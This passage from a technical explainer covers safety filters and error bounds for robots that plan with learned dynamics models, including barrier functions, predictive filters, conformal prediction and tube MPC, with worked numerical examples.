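minimize ½‖u − u_p‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(a(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ∇h is the gradient, the list of rates at which h changes with each state variable. This is a *quadratic program*, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. With one constraint and no limits on the action, there is even an explicit formula for the answer. The filter needs only the current state and doesn't predict a path, so all the foresight has to be in h.

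For the warehouse robot, h can be the gap minus v²/4. The gap shrinks at speed v and the speed changes at rate u, so h′ = −v − uv/2. Suppose the robot is 1.5 m from the shelf, moving at 2 m/s, and the planner proposes to hold that speed. Then h is 0.5 m. With α(h) = 1·h per second, the condition is −2 − u ≥ −0.5, so u can be at most −1.5 m/s². The filter therefore replaces "hold speed" with braking at 1.5 m/s². With α(h) = 4·h, it would allow the proposed action but require harder braking later.

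### Adding model error to the barrier condition

Let e be the difference between the real rate of change of the state and the rate the model predicts, so that x′ = a(x) + B(x)u + e. The rate of change of h gains an extra term:

h′ = ∇h·(a + Bu) + ∇h·e

The filter can calculate the first term but doesn't know the second. If the size of e never exceeds an error bound ε, the second term is never below −‖∇h‖ε. A robust filter subtracts this worst case before it checks the condition:

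∇h·(a + Bu) − ‖∇h‖ε ≥ −α(h)

If ε is a true bound, any action that passes also satisfies the original condition for the real machine. Estimating ε from data is a separate problem. In the formula, a given model error matters more where h is steep.

In the warehouse example, only the robot's acceleration is uncertain, by up to 0.4 m/s². At 2 m/s, h changes by 1 m for each 1 m/s change in speed, so the filter subtracts a margin of 0.4 m/s. At 1.5 m from the shelf, this raises the required braking from 1.5 to 1.9 m/s². Closer to the shelf, the same margin raises it above the 2 m/s² that the robot can command.

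| Gap at 2 m/s | Braking required without a margin | With a margin, same h | With a margin, h based on 1.6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 m | 1.5 m/s² | 1.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |
| 1.25 m | 1.75 m/s² | 2.15 m/s² (unavailable) | 2.0 m/s² |
| 1.10 m | 1.9 m/s² | 2.3 m/s² (unavailable) | outside the set |

Besides subtracting a margin, the designer therefore has to shrink the set so that every state in it still has an action that meets the stricter condition. In the last column, h is the gap minus v²/3.2, the same function that reachability gave. The filter then never requires more than 2 m/s² inside the set, but the robot counts as safe only if the gap is at least 1.25 m.

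For most robots, nobody has a formula for a suitable h. Lunardi and colleagues note that there is no general method for constructing h for nonlinear systems, and that a learned h is hard to verify over all the states of a complex machine.

### The predictive safety filter

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, use the terminal constraint in a filter that needs neither a complete safe set nor a barrier function. Any source can propose the action, such as a neural network still in training or a student driver. The filter then looks for a backup plan that satisfies all the limits, ends in a known safe set and starts with an action as close as possible to the proposed one. There are three possible results:

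- A backup plan exists that starts with the proposed action. The filter passes the action unchanged.
- Backup plans exist, but only with other first actions. The filter carries out the one closest to the proposal.
- The filter finds no new backup plan of full length. It follows the last one it found, solving the problem again over the steps that remain. Once the machine reaches the known safe set, a prepared controller takes over.

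The known safe set can be small, for example the states around a standstill, because any state from which the filter can plan a safe backup path to the set also counts as safe. But the filter has to solve a complete planning problem in every cycle. A related method, *model predictive shielding*, needs less computation because it fixes the backup controller in advance and only simulates it to check whether it would reach the safe set from the next state.

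A predictive filter can intervene later and more forcefully than the barrier filter. If the brakes perform exactly as modeled, it lets the warehouse robot hold 2 m/s until the shelf is 1.2 m away, since one more step leaves the 1 m it needs to stop. The barrier filter with α(h) = 1·h starts to slow the robot 3 m from the shelf.

In the simple version of the filter, Wabersich and Zeilinger assume that the model is exactly right in a known region of states and actions, and they require backup plans to stay there. The full version allows for an uncertain model by planning with a *tube*, a region around the predicted path that should contain the real one, and guarantees safety with a chosen probability. But Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that "minor deviations can lead to failure of the filter" if its assumptions about the model don't hold. They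 add a second planning problem with softened limits. It always has a solution, which steers the machine back towards states where the original filter works. The software then has an action to take after a violation, but the machine may break a limit on the way back.

### Planning with learned safe sets

The 2026 study by Lunardi and colleagues tested using a neural network to define S. Their network takes a robot arm's position and direction of movement and estimates the highest speed from which the arm can still stop without hitting anything. A state belongs to S if the arm's speed is below that estimate minus a safety margin of α per cent.

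Nobody can in general guarantee that a learned set is exactly control-invariant, so line 4 of the proof can fail. The team sampled 100,000 states near the edge of one learned set and found no way to stay in the set from 0.91% of them. Letting the arm leave the set and return within 45 steps reduced the failures only to 0.62%. The weakest condition they tested requires that whenever the arm can reach the set in a certain fixed number of steps, it can also reach it in some larger number, up to 45. This condition failed for only 0.02% of the states.

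The study therefore used planners that need only weaker conditions than control invariance. One of them requires at least one predicted state, not necessarily the last, to lie in S. If the arm is due to reach S in ten steps, the next plan must reach it in nine, and so on. The planner also tries to get the last state into S, and the count resets when it succeeds. If few steps remain, the arm follows a separately computed path to a standstill.

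The researchers tested each planner on 400 simulated reaching tasks, with four of the arm's six joints moving. With a 15-step horizon, a planner without a terminal constraint failed in almost 70% of tasks by hitting something or exceeding a joint limit. A planner that had to end every plan at a standstill never failed, but its cost was always more than 30% above the best known solution's. With a 45-step horizon and a safety margin above 30%, the planner with the moving condition failed in under 2% of tasks, at a cost 15% to 18% above the best.

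These tests used an exact model of the arm. In further tests, the researchers randomly changed the simulated arm's masses and related properties, and failures rose with the size of the change. None of the planners accounts for model error, so the researchers manually added margins of 0.4% of each joint's range and 1.5 mm around obstacles. They did this by loosening the limits in the simulated world, because tightening the planner's own limits would have required retraining the network for every margin. Larger margins led to fewer failures, but the researchers did not derive them from an error bound, so the tests don't show what margin another arm would need.

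The planner also controlled a real six-joint arm that followed a box in a person's hand, and the arm broke no limits. Friction in the joints made feedback unreliable, so each new plan started from the state the previous plan had predicted, not the measured state. This made line 2 of the proof true by construction inside the planner, but the real arm depended on its built-in motor controller to stay close to the prediction.

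### Training a filter to stay where the model is certain

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, a method for robots that learn by trial and error and should not fail while they learn. Both the filter and the model are neural networks. The method trains an ensemble of seven models on the same task and treats their combined prediction as uncertain where they disagree too much.

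The filter trains only inside this learned model. It receives a reward for each step in which the robot is safe and within the region where the model has low uncertainty, and a large penalty if the robot becomes unsafe or leaves that region. In each state, the finished filter allows some actions and replaces any other action with the nearest allowed one. The robot then collects new data with the filter running. Retraining the model on this data enlarges the low-uncertainty region, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

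The researchers tested the method in simulation on a cart that balances a pole while it drives to a target, and on a two-legged walker. Averaged over ten runs, it had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than three other learning methods. On the cart task it failed at most once per run. It performed the tasks as well as or better than the other two safety methods, but not as well as a method with no safety mechanism.

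The count leaves out the first model's training data, which the researchers gathered without safety limits. Collecting it took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker. Without suitable existing recordings, a real robot could fall many times while collecting 4 million steps of data.

Dyna-SAuR also lacks a proof that its model is accurate in the region it classifies as certain. Eisele and colleagues write that safety carries over to the real system only as far as the model is accurate there. For the cart, they checked the model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with the simulator on two grids of states. Every tested case classified as certain had a one-step error below 0.01. The grids were two-dimensional slices of a four-dimensional state space, and the team reported no such check for the walker, which has 17 state variables.

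### Barrier conditions for clutter and generated plans

A robot that reaches into a full cupboard has to push things aside, so its safety limit must allow some contact. *Learning to Nudge* (Jin, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) limits how far a bottle may tilt, to 15°. Its barrier function takes the arm's next position and the recent movements of one bottle and estimates whether that bottle will stay safe. A safety filter evaluates the function for each bottle and uses the lowest value. The filter tries actions close to the proposed one, and the robot carries out the nearest that keeps the lowest value at or above zero.

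The paper includes a version of the robust condition for discrete time steps. If the model's error in a bottle's next state is at most ε, and h changes by at most L per unit of change in that state, a margin of σ = Lε is enough. But the learned function captures the bottles' movement only implicitly, so there is no separate model whose error could be measured. The experiments instead use one version trained with σ = 0.01 and another with σ = 0.02, and the paper reports that too small a margin can lead to violations.

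The function was trained on scenes with four bottles and tested with 4, 10, 20 and 40, in 100 simulated runs each. With σ = 0.02, no bottle exceeded the limit in the scenes with 4 or 10. Some runs with 20 and 40 bottles failed, and the maximum tilt in those runs averaged 17.7° and 18.9°, respectively. When the arm moved straight to its target without a filter, the corresponding averages were between 46° and 68°. A tilt of 19° may be harmless for a closed bottle, but it breaks the limit the barrier condition was meant to enforce. The simulator also supplied the exact position of every bottle, whereas a filter that works on compact codes for camera images would add errors.

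*SAD-Flower* (Huang, Lederer and colleagues, 2026) applies barrier conditions to a generative planner, a neural network that produces a whole path at once. The planner starts with random numbers and gradually reshapes them into a path that resembles its training data. The barrier conditions act on this reshaping, not on the robot's movement. Later in the process, a quadratic program adds the smallest correction that will bring every state and action within its limits by the end. A further condition forces consecutive states to agree with the model of the robot's motion, so that the robot can follow the path.

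Huang and colleagues prove that the finished path meets all these conditions if the quadratic program has a solution throughout. In five simulated benchmark settings, from mazes to block stacking, their planner never broke the safety limits, while each of six other generative planners broke them in at least one setting. The corrections can reduce performance where the limits conflict with the task. On a one-legged robot that had to hop forward while staying below a height limit, the planner scored 0.93, against 1.12 for the best competitor, which broke the limit.

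They also trained the same hopping robot's motion model on less and less data. There were still no safety violations with 1% of the data, but some appeared at 0.1%. This suggests that the planner tolerates moderate model error, but the experiment varied the amount of data, not the size of the error, so it doesn't show how much error is too much. The proof also covers only the steps within one path. It contains no terminal constraint, so a path can meet every condition and still end like the warehouse robot's first plan, 5 cm from the shelf at full speed.

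## Measuring how wrong a learned model can be

The robust barrier condition works only if the model error stays below the bound ε, which engineers have to estimate from data. The model's average error on recordings held out of training is usually smaller than its error for the action a planner is about to choose, because the average covers only the actions in those recordings.

### Why the chosen plan has a larger error than average

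Suppose a robot compares 1,000 plans that would each actually pass 1 m from a wall. The model predicts each clearance with an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The planner picks the plan with the largest predicted clearance. The largest of 1,000 such errors is 3.24 standard deviations on average, or 1.6 m, so the chosen plan has a predicted clearance of about 2.6 m on average.

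| Plans compared | Expected predicted clearance of the chosen plan | Real clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 m | 1 m |
| 10 | 1.8 m | 1 m |
| 100 | 2.3 m | 1 m |
| 1,000 | 2.6 m | 1 m |
| 10,000 | 2.9 m | 1 m |

The model has no bias, and a test on randomly chosen plans would correctly give a typical error of 0.5 m, so the optimism comes only from the selection. A safety limit doesn't remove this optimism. If the robot had to stay 2 m from the wall, the planner should reject every plan, but about 23 of the 1,000 would pass the check, and the planner would choose one of those.

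In practice, similar plans have similar errors, so 1,000 plans offer fewer than 1,000 independent chances for an error to make a plan look better than it is. However, a planner that follows the slope of the cost function can move step by step towards an error that random sampling would have missed.

### Evidence that planners exploit model error

Researchers call this effect *model exploitation*. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured it on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot's model predicts compact codes for camera images, and its planner repeatedly adjusts the actions to bring the predicted code closer to a subgoal's code. The team could reset the simulator to exactly the same state and carry out each plan.

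Over 720 starting states, the real distance to the subgoal (squared, in the code's units) fell from 25.3 to 23.0 during the first 10 adjustments. After 90 adjustments it was 23.4. The extra search mostly reduced the predicted distance, which kept falling throughout, and the gap between the real and predicted distances grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

The team then gave the same model candidate actions from different sources. The gap averaged 1.9 for actions taken from recordings and 17.4 for actions the planner had optimized. The model ranked the recorded actions moderately well but ranked the optimized ones no better than chance. A test on recordings would have missed most of the error that mattered for planning. Liu and colleagues got better results by generating candidates that resemble recorded behaviour and searching less.

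Other experiments found little exploitation:

- *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners. Each one overestimated its future reward by about 2, which the study attributes to how it fitted its estimate of later rewards. It found no evidence that combining slope-based search with sampling made exploitation worse than sampling alone.
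- *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual reward on a simulated double pendulum, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.
- Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, trained a policy for a hopping robot on short predictions, and its predicted and real rewards were highly correlated.

How much a planner exploits the model's errors seems to depend on how hard it searches, how far ahead it predicts and how far it moves from the training data. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) derives an upper bound on the model's error for the first candidates a planner draws. The bound includes a penalty that grows as those candidates differ more from the training data, and it no longer directly applies once the planner refines its search.

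An average also gives every error the same weight, although some matter much more for the decision. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the error into a part shared by all candidate actions and a part that differs between them. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, but in six of those 14, correcting only the differing part improved the choice of action more than correcting the shared part. A shared error often leaves the ranking of plans intact, but it can still lead the planner to break a safety limit. If a model overestimates every plan's clearance by 1 m, the planner can rank the plans correctly and still choose one that hits a wall.

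In *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), a simulated agent had a noisy estimate of one variable that determined which of two goals it should approach. It walked into a hazard in 35 of 240 runs. The total prediction error did not distinguish these runs from the successful ones.

### Lipschitz bounds around the training data

One way to bound the error of a new action is to limit how quickly the error can change between that action and a known one. Let z stand for a state and action together, and e(z) for the model error there. A *Lipschitz constant* L is a limit on the slope of e:

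‖e(z) − e(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖ for all z and z′ in the region

If b is the greatest distance from any point in the region to its nearest training point, and e_T is the largest error at a training point, then the error anywhere in the region is at most

ε = L·b + e_T

*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with L = 0.192, b = 0.363 and e_T = 0.116. The error bound, Lb + e_T, is then 0.070 + 0.116 = 0.186. It covers every point in the region at once, so it remains valid however extensively the planner searches, provided the planner stays inside the region.

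L is difficult to determine because no finite set of samples can reveal the steepest slope with certainty. Knuth and colleagues calculate slopes between many random pairs of points, record the largest in each batch, and fit these maxima with a distribution that has an upper limit. Their estimate is that limit plus a statistical margin, which they set so that each estimate is high enough with a probability of 97.5%. The method needs three such constants, so the probability that all three estimates are high enough is about 93%. This figure is exact only as the batches become infinitely large.

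The method also assumes that the same state and action always lead to the same result. If the state doesn't include the road surface, the same state and action can produce braking of 8 m/s² on one occasion and 4.5 m/s² on another, so no finite L exists. Even if the state includes the surface, the edge of a patch of ice makes L very large, and samples taken only on dry road won't show this.

In 20 runs with a simulated seven-joint arm, the largest deviation from the planned path was 0.107, within the bound of 0.111, and the arm hit nothing. When a planner used the same kind of model but ignored the bound, it left the region and the arm hit a table. In a related test without obstacles, that planner planned about nine times faster, and Knuth and colleagues suspect that it exploited the model's errors outside the region.

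Keeping b small takes a lot of data. The simulated drone has six state variables and six action variables, and its model was trained on nine million points collected near hovering flight. In twelve dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest point takes roughly 2¹², or 4,096, times as many points.

### Gaussian-process confidence intervals

A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that predicts a mean μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) for every state and action. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows away from it. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, use the following bound for each state variable i:

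|f_i(z) − μ_i(z)| ≤ √β σ_i(z), with √β = B + √(ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(n/δ))

Here f_i is the true function, n is the number of state variables, s is the standard deviation of the measurement noise and δ is the permitted probability of failure. K is a table of how similar each pair of data points is, and the term containing it grows as data accumulates. B is a limit on the *norm* of the true function, which measures how large the function is and how sharply it varies.

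With four state variables, δ = 5%, a determinant term of 10 and B = 2, √β is 6.3. This makes the interval more than three times as wide as the usual 95% interval of about two standard deviations. But with a probability of at least 95%, it holds for all states and actions at once and after every update of the model. Like the Lipschitz bound, it remains valid whatever the planner selects.

The proof assumes B is known, but data can't determine it, because a function can match every measurement and still vary sharply in between. If the true value of B in the example were 5 instead of 2, the interval would have to be 9.3 standard deviations wide, and the one in use would be too narrow. Under the smoothness assumptions engineers usually make, no finite B exists for a sudden loss of grip at the edge of an ice patch. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic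 Dynamics*, recommend overestimating such limits when they are unknown, which is safe but slows learning.

Gaussian processes also become slow with large data sets. Faster approximations usually underestimate the uncertainty, according to *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

### Disagreement within an ensemble

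Neural networks don't come with a standard deviation of this kind. A common substitute is the disagreement between several networks trained on the same task, which Dyna-SAuR's filter uses. Janner and colleagues train each member on a different random resample of the data, so that the members agree where data is plentiful and can differ where it is scarce. For M members with predictions f_1, …, f_M and mean f̄, the disagreement is

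s(z) = √( (1/M) Σ ‖f_i(z) − f̄(z)‖² )

A planner can avoid actions for which s is large. This is cheap and often useful, but it yields an error bound only under the assumption that the real error is at most some multiple of s. No theorem guarantees that. If y is the true outcome, the members' average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

(1/M) Σ ‖f_i − y‖² = ‖f̄ − y‖² + s²

The ensemble provides s², but the planner needs ‖f̄ − y‖, the error of the mean prediction. Suppose five networks trained only on dry-road braking predict decelerations of 7.8, 7.9, 8.0, 8.1 and 8.2 m/s² on a wet road, where the brakes deliver 4.5 m/s². The predictions have a standard deviation of 0.14 m/s², but their mean is wrong by 3.5 m/s², about 25 times as much. The networks agree despite this error because none of them was trained on wet-road data.

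### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns past errors into a bound without assuming anything about the inside of the model. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, describe the simplest version, *split* conformal prediction:

1. Set aside n cases that played no part in training the model.
2. Calculate the size of the model's error in each case.
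3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. For a permitted failure rate α, take the error at position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ as the bound. The brackets mean rounding up.

The next error then stays within the bound with probability at least 1 − α if all n + 1 errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the errors is equally probable, as when the cases are independent draws from the same source. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the sorted list, and the bound covers at least a fraction 1 − α of those positions.

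Suppose a plan has 15 steps and the probability that at least one step exceeds its bound may be at most 10%. Because risk adds up over the steps, each step may have a failure rate of α = 0.1/15, or 1/150. Srinivasan and colleagues used this setting.

- With 999 calibration errors, the position is (149/150) × 1,000 = 993.3, which rounds up to 994. The bound is the 994th smallest error.
- With 99, the position is 99.3, which rounds up to 100. There is no 100th error, so the bound is infinite.
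- With 149, the position is exactly 149. This is the smallest number of errors that gives a finite bound, and the bound is the largest error of all.

Stricter limits need more data in proportion. A total of 1% over the 15 steps takes at least 1,499 errors, and 0.1% takes 14,999.

Each replan also weakens the guarantee. If the first step of each new plan may fail with a probability of 1/150, the guaranteed probability of staying safe drops to zero after 150 plans. A robot that plans ten times a second reaches that point in 15 seconds. The real failure rate may be far lower, but the calculation no longer provides a useful bound on it.

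### How a planner breaks exchangeability

The calibration errors usually come from recorded driving or random actions, whereas the next error comes from an action that the planner chose because its prediction looked good. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans beside the wall, a bound might cover the optimistic error of a random plan with a probability of 149/150, or about 99.3%. The chosen plan has the largest optimistic error, so the bound holds for it only if it holds for all 1,000 plans, which has a probability of (149/150)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.1%.

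Engineers can reduce this problem by running the planner and calibrating on the errors of the plans it chooses. However, adding the new bound to the planner changes its choices, so they have to calibrate again. Janner and colleagues found that a model's error grew as a policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, though more slowly when the model had more training data.

Errors recorded over time are also not exchangeable, because errors a tenth of a second apart on the same road resemble each other. 1,000 errors from one drive therefore carry less information than 1,000 from separate drives.

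Barber and colleagues calculated how much coverage such differences can cost. Let Z be the list of calibration cases followed by the new case, and Zⁱ the same list with the new case and case i swapped. If case i has the weight w_i, then

loss of coverage ≤ Σ w_i d_TV(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ w_i)

The *total-variation distance* d_TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With exchangeable data, every term and the loss are zero.

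Even a small shift can make the guarantee meaningless. Suppose the cases are independent, all have equal weight, and the distribution of each calibration case is 0.05 away from that of the new case. Swapping a calibration case with the new one can change the joint distribution by almost twice that, so the guaranteed coverage of each step can drop by nearly 0.10, from 99.3% to about 90%. Over 15 steps, the permitted failures then add up to more than 100%. To keep the total below 20%, the distance would have to be no more than about 0.003, and engineers can't measure that distance without data from the new conditions.

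Even without any shift, coverage is only an average over situations. If icy roads make up 0.5% of all cases, the bound can fail every time on ice and still cover 99.5% of cases, more than the guaranteed 99.3%. Calibrating separately for ice solves this, but it requires at least 149 errors recorded on ice.

### Weighted and adaptive versions

Barber and colleagues use the weights to reduce the loss. Engineers give less weight to calibration cases that probably differ from the new one, for instance because they are older. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, also recommends giving recent data more weight. Engineers must fix the weights in advance, and the guarantee is useful only if the cases with high weights resemble the new one.

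A different weighting applies when some situations become more or less common but the outcome of each situation stays the same. It weights each calibration case by the ratio of how often its situation occurs now to how often it occurs in the calibration data. This could in principle correct for a planner choosing some actions more often than others, but the ratio must be known or estimated accurately. Weighting cannot help with actions that never occur in the calibration data.

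Srinivasan and colleagues weight calibration cases by how close they are to the planned state and action, so their bound varies from place to place. With α = 1/150, the bound is finite only if the weights add up to at least 149, which takes 1,490 cases if each has a weight of 0.1. Far from the data, the weights are too small to reach that total and the bound becomes infinite. To prove the bound, they assume that the distribution of errors changes gradually from one state to the next and that the calibration data is independent of the states the robot visits. The weights also depend on where the data lies, so the result for weights fixed in advance doesn't carry over automatically.

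In simulation, the bound held for more than 99.33% of steps when a car stayed in familiar conditions. When the car entered a region where its steering behaved differently, the model's errors at first exceeded the bound. As the car added these new errors to the calibration set, later errors fell within the bound again, but this took longer when the original set was larger. In a test with unfamiliar friction, the planner with these bounds succeeded in all ten runs, while a planner with no margin succeeded in eight. With a drone, the two planners succeeded in eight and four runs, respectively.

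*Adaptive* conformal prediction adjusts the permitted failure rate after every step:

α_{k+1} = α_k + η(α − m_k)

where m_k is 1 if the last error exceeded the bound and 0 if it didn't, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of α = 2%, one miss lowers α_k by as much as 49 successes raise it, and a lower α_k means a wider bound. Over a long run the share of misses approaches 2%, whatever the data looks like. But the bound widens only after a miss, which would be too late for the car on the wet road.

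Zhou and colleagues applied this method in July 2026 to *control-affine* models, in which the predicted next state depends linearly on the action. They combine approximate physics with a learned correction of the same form. They bound the error in the barrier condition rather than the error of every state variable. After each step, the software compares the predicted value of h(x_{k+1}) − (1 − γ)h(x_k) with the real one, where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. The filter then requires the next predicted value to be at least S, the current conformal bound on that difference. S is a single number that doesn't depend on the action, so the filter's calculation stays simple. For a cart balancing a pole, the calculation took 0.38 ms, compared with 2.5 ms for a model that wasn't control-affine.

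| Share of 100 simulated training runs with no violation | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| No safety filter | 0% | 0% |
| Filter without a margin | 19% | 0% |
| Filter with the adaptive margin | 100% | 98% |

The approximate physics was deliberately wrong, with a cart 50% too heavy and a drone 20% too light, so the margin clearly helped. The theory is weaker, because Zhou and colleagues state that each step is safe with probability 1 − α, but the adaptive method controls only the long-run average unless the errors are exchangeable. The paper's text also reverses the direction of the update, since raising α_k makes the bound smaller, not larger. 100 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 3% per run.

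### Gathering data without breaking a limit

A robot can shrink its error bound by trying actions whose results it can't yet predict well, but those are also the actions most likely to break a limit. Prajapat and colleagues resolve this with two different attitudes to uncertainty. Their method keeps the set of all models that fit inside the Gaussian-process intervals and repeats these steps:

1. Consider only plans that satisfy every limit and return to a known safe set under *all* the models.
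2. Among these, find a plan that leads to a state and action with high uncertainty under *at least one* of the models.
3. Carry out the plan, record the results and narrow the set of models.
4. Stop when no safe plan leads to high uncertainty.

The robot learns something whichever model is right. If it arrives where the chosen model predicted, it collects data at the uncertain point. If it ends up far enough from that point, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the path, and the robot has data from where the error occurred.

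Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, and its model specifies only that the brakes can slow it at between 3 and 9 m/s². With the weakest brakes in this range, it needs 37.5 m to stop. If the road is clear for 60 m, the car can brake hard safely for every value in the range and measure the actual deceleration. Coasting briefly would be just as safe but would reveal nothing about the brakes. If the car measures 4.5 m/s², give or take 0.3, its worst-case stopping distance from 15 m/s falls to 26.8 m.

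Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the robot never violates a constraint and finishes exploring in finite time. Halving the permitted error raises their upper bound on the number of rounds at least fourfold. A second version of the method explores only as far as the task requires. It stops when the best reward that any of the models allows is close to the best reward it can guarantee.

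The proof requires an initial safe set, a controller that keeps the robot in that set under every model, and that the robot can move between any two states in the set. It also requires the limit B and a limit on the noise. The robot can't discover a safe way of moving if every route to it from what the robot already knows passes through unsafe behaviour.

Brogat-Motte and colleagues study systems with random disturbances, such as a drone in turbulence. Their method can start from a single control known to be safe. It estimates the probability that each new control will keep the system safe and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. If the requirement is 95%, a control with an estimate of 99% and a margin of 3 percentage points passes. Among the controls that pass, the method tries the one with the highest uncertainty. The system must also be able to return to its starting conditions after each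 trial, which is easier for a drone in a test hall than for a car in traffic.

The proofs for both methods assume that the system doesn't change while the robot learns about it. A car that has measured its brakes on wet asphalt has to widen its bound again before it reaches a bridge that may be icy.

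## Planning with a margin for model error

Most of the error bounds so far cover a single step. A planner predicts ten or thirty steps ahead, and each prediction starts from the previous one, so an error in the first step shifts the starting point of every later one.

Let z_k be the planned state after k steps, x_k the real state, and e_k the distance between them. The machine starts the next step up to e_k away from the plan, and the model may be wrong by up to ε about that step. If one step can stretch the distance between two states by a factor of at most L, then

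e_{k+1} ≤ L e_k + ε

Here L describes the machine's motion, whereas in the Lipschitz bound it limited the slope of the model error. If the machine starts exactly on the plan, the inequality adds up to

e_k ≤ ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^{k−1})

With ε = 5 cm, the bound grows as follows:

| Steps | L = 1.1 | L = 1 | L = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 m | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| 5 | 0.31 m | 0.25 m | 0.17 m |
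| 15 | 1.59 m | 0.75 m | 0.24 m |
| 30 | 8.2 m | 1.5 m | 0.25 m |

The bound grows exponentially if L is above 1, but if L is below 1 it never exceeds ε/(1 − L), which is 0.25 m for L = 0.8.

L depends partly on how the machine responds to deviations. Suppose a deviation grows by 10% per step when a robot simply carries out its planned actions v_k. A *tracking controller* adds a correction in proportion to the deviation:

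u_k = v_k + K(x_k − z_k)

If one unit of action moves the next state by one unit, K = −0.3 reduces the factor from 1.1 to 0.8.

An MPC planner replans from the measured state, so the robot corrects its deviations even without a tracking controller. But if the prediction leaves out these future corrections, the planner uses a deviation bound of 1.6 m and rejects paths that the robot could easily follow. The plan therefore has to include the tracking controller. The planned actions also have to leave part of the robot's action range unused for the controller's correction, which is 0.075 units at a deviation of 0.25 m.

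### Tubes and tightened limits

The *tube* is the region within e_k of the planned path. In *constraint tightening*, the planner checks the planned path against stricter limits so that the whole tube stays within the safety limits. If the limit is a minimum distance, the planner adds the tube's radius, e_k, to it.

Suppose a robot 0.6 m wide has to pass through a doorway 1.5 m wide. Driving through the middle leaves 0.45 m on each side. With L = 1.1, the tube becomes too wide at the seventh step, so the planner can accept only paths that clear the doorway within six steps. With L = 0.8, the tube always fits, with 0.2 m to spare on each side.

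The classical version, *tube MPC*, uses a tube of fixed size. Engineers choose K in advance and calculate a set that the deviation cannot leave as long as the model error stays below ε. They then tighten every limit by that set. Planning takes hardly more computation than in ordinary MPC.

With tube MPC, the proof of recursive feasibility also no longer has to assume that the real next state equals the predicted one. The real state only has to lie in the tube, because the rest of the old plan already leaves room for the deviation. The proof now assumes instead that no error ever exceeds ε. A single larger error can push the machine out of the tube, where the proof no longer applies.

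A tube of fixed width works well for a drone in wind of known maximum strength. It works less well for a learned model, whose error may be small near the training data and large elsewhere, because a single value of ε must cover the largest error in any state. More recent methods therefore let the width of the tube vary along the path.

### Gaussian-process tubes with a way back

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, built such a tube from Gaussian-process intervals. Their planner describes the possible states after each step by an ellipsoid and calculates the next ellipsoid as follows:

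1. Move the current ellipsoid forward with a linear approximation of the model, including the tracking controller.
2. Add a second ellipsoid that covers the Gaussian-process interval at the centre, the error of the linear approximation, and any change in the model error between the centre and the edge.
3. Enclose the sum of the two in a new ellipsoid.

Every ellipsoid must satisfy the limits, and the last must lie inside a known safe set. If the planner finds no such plan, the machine falls back on the previous plan, as with the predictive safety filter. The machine stays safe for its entire operating time with a chosen probability, because the intervals hold for all states and actions at once.

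The enclosing ellipsoid in line 3 is always somewhat larger than necessary, and the excess accumulates with each step. Koller and colleagues tested horizons of one to five steps on a simulated pendulum that had to stay upright while the planner collected informative data. With one step, the pendulum could barely leave the safe set. Four steps worked best, while with five, the last ellipsoid was at first too large for the planner to explore much.

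These runs used intervals of two standard deviations because the width the theory requires can be overly cautious. The safety proof therefore doesn't cover the runs.

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, by Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, separates safety from performance. The planner calculates a short path back to the safe set and a longer path for the task, and both must begin with the same action. This can work better than choosing the task action first and then replacing it with the nearest safe one. In the paper's example, an agent at position 0 can step to −1, stay, or step to +1. The highest reward is at −1, which is forbidden, and the second-highest is at +1. The safe action closest to stepping to −1 is staying, so the replacement method would leave the agent at 0 forever, while planning both paths together would take it to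 +1.

The team tested the method on a simulated cart that had to carry an upright pole to a target near the end of a rail. With a two-step return path, none of the 48 runs in each setting failed. A planner that used approximate chance constraints but had no return path failed in 88% of runs with a 5-step horizon, 10% with 10 steps and 19% with 15. With the short horizon, the planner missed later consequences. With the long one, the solver sometimes found no plan, and the cart had no backup plan to follow. In the 15-step setting, the return path raised the average objective value (lower is better) of successful final runs only from 153 to 163.

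Koller and colleagues fixed the correction gains K before planning, because optimizing them together with the path was slow and numerically unstable.

### Contraction metrics and a trusted region

A fixed K also works poorly when the effect of a correction changes with the state. For example, a car has to steer back to its path because it cannot move sideways, and the effect of steering depends on its heading and speed.

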